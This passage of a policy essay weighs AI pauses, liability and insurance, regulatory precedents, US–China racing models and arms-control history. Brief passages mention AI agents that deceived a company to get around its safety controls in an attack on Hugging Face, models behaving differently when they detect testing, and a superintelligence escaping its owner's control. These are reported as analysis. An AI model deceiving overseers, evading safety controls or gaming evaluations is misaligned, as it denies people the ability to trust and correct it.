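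A pause that ends when a system passes its tests has an advantage over one that ends on a fixed date. Bostrom modelled imperfect tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. In one scenario, testing shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raised the risk at launch. In another, it lengthened the wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowered the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. Tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

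Companies could help others judge the value of a pause by reporting how many researchers and how much computing power they assign to safety before and during it, and whether their systems then fail fewer tests. A company that postponed a release but kept the same people working on a more powerful model would delay the benefits for its users and might gain little safety.

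## Does regulation lower the danger or add another?

A company that gains little from extra safety work has little reason to do it, even if its releases are on hold. Supporters of regulation argue that markets won't correct this, because nobody could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe. Sceptics reply that regulators fail too, and that the powers needed to prevent every catastrophe would themselves be dangerous.

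### Harm too large to pay for

People or companies are "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the damages a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), explains why this makes them careless. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 as if it would cost $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It will choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

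*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *y* the company's assets and *h* the harm. The best choice for society would minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, so the company spends too little whenever *y* is smaller than *h*.

Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the expected liability is only $1 billion, so the company bears 1% of the expected harm. A $5 billion safety programme that halved the risk would prevent $50 billion in expected harm but save the company only $500 million, so managers who thought only about the company's money would reject it.

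The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a programme to halve the risk cost $800 million. Under strict liability the company would refuse, because the programme would reduce its expected liability by only $500 million. If courts treated the programme as the required standard of care, the company would accept, because the spending would free it from the whole $1 billion of expected liability. But courts can require only precautions that somebody has already worked out. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability because it also rewards companies for finding new ones. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping tigers, where strict liability already applies.

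In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) doubts that the main problem is damages too large for AI developers to pay. He asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and many start-ups probably could not, though a $100 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt every company on his list. He does not expect that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He gives more weight to the race for market share, the fact that safety research also benefits competitors, and founders' overconfidence. Trout works for an AI insurer and had previously argued the opposite, which makes his change of mind more credible.

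### Three proposed repairs

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for more of the harm it might cause before anything goes wrong. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. He can lose only what he owns, so his expected liability is $1,000, but if the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful he is, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If the insurer cannot see this, his premium stays the same whatever he does, and insurance may make him less careful.

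Cyber insurers often could not tell how secure their customers were. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that these insurers relied on questionnaires and based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so customers with better security got little discount. Insurers will have even fewer past claims to learn from when they try to price coverage for an AI catastrophe.

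Insurers are reluctant to cover damage from AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that California's law counts as catastrophic. Requiring companies to buy insurance would create demand, but without liability it probably won't make them bear the cost of the harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which had suggested that insurance alone would be enough.

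Trout wants a narrow mandate requiring the major AI developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. American nuclear operators already share losses. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about the safety of the others. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the total coverage at $15.5 billion, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* now puts it at more than $16 billion. Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

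The comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. CSIS notes that a nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred known plants, while a defect in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. The nuclear fund would also cover only about 1/6,500 of the losses from a $100 trillion catastrophe.

Weil would make companies pay extra for near misses, since nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and causes each $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that using the system had also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim. That award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. Legislators would probably have to change the law to allow it, because American courts rarely accept a ratio above nine to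 one and punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness.

The method also works only if near misses are fairly common. In the trillion-dollar company's case, punitive damages would have to add almost $100 billion to its expected costs. If it had a 10% chance of a near miss, the award would have to be about $1 trillion, everything the company owns. If near misses were rarer, the award would be more than the company could pay. A participant in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* conceded another problem, that companies might eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones.

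A third proposal, from Trout (2024) in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is for the state to charge developers a fee each time they train a large model. The fee would be based on a survey of experts' risk estimates. Because it is collected in advance, it works even for extinction, after which the state could compensate nobody. But officials have to estimate the risk accurately. For the trillion-dollar company, the correct fee is about $100 billion, and an official who put the risk at 0.001% instead of 0.1% would charge $1 billion. Informed forecasters disagree about AI risk by more than this factor of 100. The nuclear programme avoided the difficulty by basing its fees on a plant's maximum power output, but this meant that operators saved nothing by running their plants more safely.

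All three repairs depend on someone outside the market to impose a duty or estimate the danger. Market liberals are right that regulators lack knowledge, but when the harm is too large to pay for, the remedies market liberals prefer require much of the same knowledge.

### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Flying has become far safer under strict regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Passenger numbers rose more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, so safety rules did not stop the industry from growing. Regulation doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety, because engines got better and airlines lose customers after crashes. In 1978 the United States deregulated fares and routes but kept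 its safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. Market liberals could therefore be right about economic regulation but wrong about safety regulation.

Aviation also illustrates the danger of regulatory capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Medicines provide the best evidence that caution can cause deaths. In 1960 an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman later found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. Critics answer that some of the drugs that the law kept off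 the market may have been useless.

A later reform allows a cleaner comparison. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the regulator hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. This supports having a better-staffed regulator more than having no regulator, because companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

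Drug trials work partly because one patient's reaction doesn't affect another's. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000. By the same method, it would take 3 million trials without a disaster to show that an AI model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each time someone uses it. Computers could run that many trials, but the results would tell us little about the model's risk in ordinary use if it behaved differently when it detected a test.

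Safety rules for nuclear power can increase deaths if they lead utilities to burn coal or gas instead. Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, estimates that coal kills about 24.6 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas 2.8 and nuclear power 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, producing the same amount from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, or about 4,000 in 20 years. UN agencies projected in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill the same number among the people most exposed to its radiation.

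Weil blames regulation for almost entirely stifling American nuclear power. High interest rates, slower growth in demand and badly managed projects also contributed, so it is uncertain what share of deaths from coal resulted from regulation. Nor can anyone count the nuclear accidents that regulation prevented.

| Case | What it shares with AI or engineered pathogens | What differs |
|---|---|---|
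| Aviation | Complex systems that outsiders struggle to inspect | A crash is local and visible, and investigators can learn from it before the next one |
| Medicines | Delay harms people who would have benefited | A bad drug does not copy itself, and a regulator can withdraw it |
| Nuclear power | Rare disasters dominate public fear, and substitutes carry their own risks | Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, and its worst accident would not end humanity |

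The absence of warning accidents weakens the aviation comparison most. Engineered pathogens share this problem with AI, because one release could spread worldwide before anyone investigated the cause. The nuclear comparison is a problem for supporters of a pause, because they have to ask what people would use instead of AI. If hospitals kept relying on doctors who made more mistakes than the delayed AI system, patients would die, much as people died from the smoke of coal burned in place of nuclear power.

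### Power that outlasts the danger

Regulation could also cause a catastrophe by giving too much power to the state. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a permanent totalitarian government could be worse than extinction. Past totalitarian governments weakened when a dictator died and when people could see life was better abroad. Better surveillance could help future rulers choose loyal successors, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison.

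Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall and 25% if only one remained. If a powerful global AI agency had a 4% chance (an invented figure) of growing into a single world government, it would add about one percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny by Caplan's estimates. Someone who considers that outcome as bad as extinction should accept the agency only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a percentage point. But Caplan's figures are guesses, and inspection alone does not turn an agency into a government, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has existed since 1957.

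In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that preventing a technological catastrophe might require watching everyone. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anybody could have made them from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% would still miss eight. Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" in which people wear cameras and microphones, and argued that it would be affordable. He did not recommend building it now, and he recognised that a tyrant could misuse it.

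Anyone who accepts both arguments faces a choice between two catastrophes only with technologies that almost anybody can make. Where production passes through a few suppliers, governments can watch those suppliers instead of the public. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and some screening systems use encryption so the operator never sees a customer's design. Frontier AI also has few suppliers now, because training a model takes enormous computing power. Cheaper training is the development most likely to make Bostrom's dilemma real for AI, because it would weaken this protection.

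Legislators can limit the powers they grant in other ways. Trout recommends expiry dates, which nuclear and terrorism insurance programmes have used. Publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing appeals would guard against the favouritism Londoño complained of. Buterin's requirement for several independent signatures would stop one government from shutting down only its rivals' chips. Having no regulator carries a similar risk, because there might be no one able to stop a company that controlled a superintelligence.

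### Early results in Europe and California

In August 2025 the European Union began requiring developers of general-purpose AI models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that helps companies comply, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The signatures are weak evidence of safety, because the companies that signed had already published safety policies.

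The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so enforcement has had little time to change what they do. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest. That delay is therefore weak evidence of how the rules for general-purpose models have worked.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its author, Scott Wiener, said a month later that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state was not fully ready for the law. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* reported early in the year that the emergency office had not released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead. The attorney general had announced plans to hire an AI expert and technologists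 for enforcement, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

Measured compliance costs are hard to find under either law. If a company needed 20 employees for the work at $300,000 a year each (both figures are invented), the $6 million total would be 1.2% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, but 0.03% for one with $20 billion. Costs of this size would not noticeably slow the leading developers, who went on releasing models in 2026. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for them (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the company with $20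 billion in revenue.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in California's reporting duty. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. The law treats deception separately, so the attack might still count if OpenAI's agents deceived the company to get around its safety controls. OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' role five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, within the 15 days the law allows for a report. The law may not have influenced the admission, since Hugging Face was already investigating.

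California's politicians evidently thought SB 53 was not enough. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November the state recommended emergency plans and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

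### Which measures hold up best

The objections are weakest against disclosure and independent audits. These measures give officials little power to stop a product, and they produce information that courts, insurers and regulators lack. Liability is a useful addition for harms that companies can pay for.

| Measure | How well it survives | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Very well, though companies may publish empty documents | Incidents that companies had hidden or described misleadingly |
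| Independent audit | Well, if the auditor doesn't fear losing its client | Serious faults that auditors missed |
| Approval before release | Only for a few very capable models and specific dangers | Tests that reliably predict dangerous behaviour would strengthen it; long delays without safer models would weaken it |
| Liability | Well for payable harms, badly for extinction | Frequent near misses that resemble the worst cases |
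| Export and security controls | Well for protecting model weights; export bans depend on how rivals respond | Thefts despite the controls, or rivals' success without the technology |
| A pause | Poorly without a clear end and a way to verify it | A way to check compliance without watching everyone |
| International agreement | Well if narrow, poorly if it creates a single authority | Inspections that work without exposing secrets |

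Modest evidence supports disclosure. Pilots in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially since 1976, and CSIS wants a similar database for AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the country lost about twenty years of cybersecurity data because officials expected insurers to collect it.

From January 2027, California must publish anonymized summaries of reported incidents, and from 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits. Researchers could check whether auditors find dangerous faults before the public does, and whether developers then fix them. If audited companies had as many serious incidents as similar unaudited companies, supporters of regulation would have to show that the audits at least made those incidents less severe.

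## Does restraint hand the advantage to a rival?

An audit in Illinois does not slow a developer in Beijing, so nationalists judge any restraint partly by what a rival will do in the meantime. Most expect the rival to pull ahead. Their objection is strong when one country stops alone for a long time, but much weaker when rivals slow down together and each can check on the other.

### When racing is the better choice

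Suppose, with invented figures, that two states could each build superintelligence. If both race, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If one yields, the risk falls to 10%, because the other no longer has to hurry, but the other is then certain to win. Let a state's own victory be worth 1, its rival's victory *v* and a catastrophe 0. Racing is better than yielding when

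0.8(0.5 + 0.5*v*) > 0.9*v*

which means when *v* is below 0.8.

The value of *v* depends on how hostile a government thinks its rival is. A government that expects to live tolerably under its rival's leadership might set *v* at 0.9 and yield, while one that expects conquest might set it at 0.1 and race.

The case for yielding also depends on the rival being more careful without competition. If the rival would run the same 20% risk alone, yielding would give up the chance of winning without reducing the risk, so racing would be better at every *v* below 1.

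Suppose both states accept limits that reduce the risk of catastrophe to 5% and leave their chances of winning equal. Joint restraint is then worth 0.95(0.5 + 0.5*v*), which beats racing at every *v* from 0 to 1 and also beats yielding. But each state may be tempted to race secretly while the other keeps the agreement. A state that does so undetected faces a 10% risk and otherwise wins, which is worth 0.9. Assume that both return to racing if inspectors catch the cheating. The last column of the table shows how likely detection must be to make cheating worth less than keeping the agreement.

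| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Race | Yield | Joint restraint | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.48 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | None |

Hostile rivals need the best inspectors, and they are probably the least willing to let them in.

### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*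 is its enmity towards the others. The value 1 − *e* is the *v* of the earlier calculation.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

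*s* = μ / (*en*)

and if this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The next table applies their formulas to the case where μ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ (the relative importance of capability) at 5 and *e* (enmity) at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

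Teams are safest when they know nothing about how capable any team is, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Inspectors might therefore make both sides hurry if they reported exactly how capable each side's models were. They would avoid much of this danger by reporting only whether each side was keeping to the limits.

The model leaves out agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use them to escape the race. It also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

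*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two states either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing control is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a rival's victory is worth 0, and the *v* of the earlier calculation becomes *C*/(1 + *C*), which reaches 0.8 only when *C* is 4. A state that fears total defeat should therefore yield only if it thinks losing control would be at least four times as bad as winning safely would be good.

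In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that are nearly level tend to race. If a catastrophe would be more damaging, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will break it. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other takes the chance to overtake it, which is what nationalists warn about. Roussel and colleagues find limited room for a moratorium at present but expect more as fear of losing control grows. They cite open letters and opinion polls, among other evidence, to show that this fear is growing, but these are weak evidence of what heads of government believe. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

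### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country has shown the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a serious state effort would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

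The article also describes how American companies have used the story. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, though commercial motives don't make the claim false.

People who believe China is a real competitor can point to what its companies say. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build general intelligence. Lower Chinese spending may reflect a shortage of advanced chips more than a lack of ambition. And a government that wanted to race in secret would not reveal that aim in a published plan.

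The public evidence suggests that in early 2026 Beijing was not running a national project to build superintelligence. It is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do if an American project came close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose model of growth and extinction risk partly supports moving faster, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to the technology. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could itself prompt the Party to do so. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the White House's plan for AI dominance had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

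Some Chinese scientists take the danger seriously. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements of concern, so their collection cannot show how common this opinion is or whether it influences the government.

### How much of a lead is there to lose?

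American companies usually release the most capable models first, but Chinese companies follow closely. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* cites estimates that in April 2026 DeepSeek V4 was three to six months behind its American equivalent. This is a rough figure for one pair of models, and companies in both countries have since released stronger ones.

If the United States leads China by about three to six months, the effect of a halt depends heavily on its length. A one-year halt would put American developers six to nine months behind, provided that Chinese developers kept up their pace. They might slow down, since they learn from the methods and models that American developers publish. A two-week delay for an audit would use up at most a sixth of a three-month lead, and less if the developer kept working on its next model during the audit.

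Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a larger lead so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if the government is willing to slow down when the time comes, and that the Trump administration had shown little interest in whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

The value of a small lead is also uncertain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy. The outcome would also depend on the gap in capability, and China would probably keep its power if its systems stayed nearly as good. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly expects Chinese laboratories to follow soon after any American breakthrough, much as other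 countries acquired the atomic bomb after the United States did. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further, arguing that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

If superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, a state loses less by coming second, so *v* is higher and the case for racing is weaker. If rapid self-improvement could make a few months' lead permanent, *v* may be close to zero. Evidence about how quickly AI can improve itself would help settle this dispute, though it would not show how bad life under the other country would be.

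### Deterrence or a national project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states could deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, another would disable its project, perhaps by a cyberattack or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Two months before it was published, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

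Deterrence requires states to see what their rivals are doing, though not to trust them. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists but still let rival governments watch and sabotage the projects. This may be possible while training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in a few large buildings. It would become harder if developers needed less hardware or spread it over many sites.

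The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would risk war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders might act if they saw an AI improving itself rapidly, but by then they might have very little time. According to IAPS, the argument also assumes that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Chinese planners who think of AI as being like electricity would have no reason to make the threat.

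*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses people who want a national project to build superintelligence, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then argues that such a project would endanger the country that ran it.

A rival that expected to become defenceless would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project or still hoped to win. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the stakes, and they think a project this large would be nearly impossible to hide. A rival that still hoped to win might actually do so. An AI able to defeat another superpower's army could also defeat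 its owner's army if it escaped control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI might gain too much power for elections and courts to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as it believes the other will also hold back. But in the earlier calculation, a state with *v* at 0.5 prefers to cheat on an agreement because secret racing carries only a 10% risk. It would prefer to keep the agreement if war, accidents and tyranny together raised that risk above 29%.

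As they acknowledge, their argument does not apply to someone who wants a general lead in AI but not a race to superintelligence. They are also optimistic about inspection, expecting a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But companies now sell versions of their most capable models to ordinary customers, so an inspector might see only a very large commercial training run.

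Barnett and Scher compare both proposals with two alternatives, the current light regulation and an internationally agreed halt. Their ratings of the four options are judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
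| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They concede that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and might have to last for decades. They therefore propose that governments first build the means to stop AI development, which they call an "off switch", and decide later whether to use it. A government that does not yet believe in the danger could accept that first step more easily than a halt.

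### What rivals have agreed to before

Rival states have accepted limits on dangerous technologies several times, and the results depended partly on what each could see of the other.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and eventually every country did. Ozone loss would have harmed all of them, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so staying out was costly, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to change their factories. Each government reports its own production, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions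 fell.

Nuclear arms control is closer to the competition over AI, because each side feared that the other would gain a military advantage. In their first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. They did not limit the warheads on each missile, which were hidden from view, and both sides kept adding them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. But inspection could not keep an agreement going once a government no longer wanted it. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic halted them in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

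Nationalists' best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The United States had given up its biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The cheating did not give Moscow a decisive advantage, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no such protection. Democracies can also resist inspection, as the United States did in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence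 laboratories.

Inspectors can count advanced AI chips and find large data centres by their demand for power, much as satellites found missile silos. But a chip that trains a forbidden model looks the same as one that trains a permitted model, just as a fermenter can make either vaccine or anthrax. A treaty could therefore limit the total amount of computing power more easily than its use. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware, which might weaken even that limit. Violations would then be harder to detect, and the states hostile enough to need an 85% chance of detection in the earlier table would be the first to leave the treaty.

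Rivals can sometimes cooperate without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because a Soviet weapon fired by mistake would have threatened Americans too. The same reasoning applies to sharing methods for keeping AI under control, although concern that a rival would benefit more may discourage it.

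### Whether hawks can sell an agreement

An agreement with a rival also needs political support at home. Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, visited China in 1972, and many people believe that a more conciliatory president would have lost too much support by doing so. The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in survey experiments published in 2019. Americans read about a fictional president, with a reputation as a hawk or a dove, who either sought better relations with a rival or did not. Seeking better relations was politically safer for the hawk, even when the attempt failed. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see the hawk as a moderate.

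Treaty votes fit this finding fairly well. Ronald Reagan's intermediate-range missile treaty passed the Senate by 93 to 5. Barack Obama's New START passed by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. Before that vote, Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. But the two treaties had different terms and came at different times, so the leaders' reputations can't explain the whole difference. The experiments isolate the effect of reputation better, but they measure reactions to an invented story in which no party leader or television channel attacked the president.

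Hawks are also less likely to want an agreement. If the experiments apply to AI, it would be easier for Trump than for a Democrat to persuade Republican voters to accept limits shared with China, even though most of those voters prefer to act alone. The dialogue and incident channel that he agreed to in September 2026 do not limit what either country may build.
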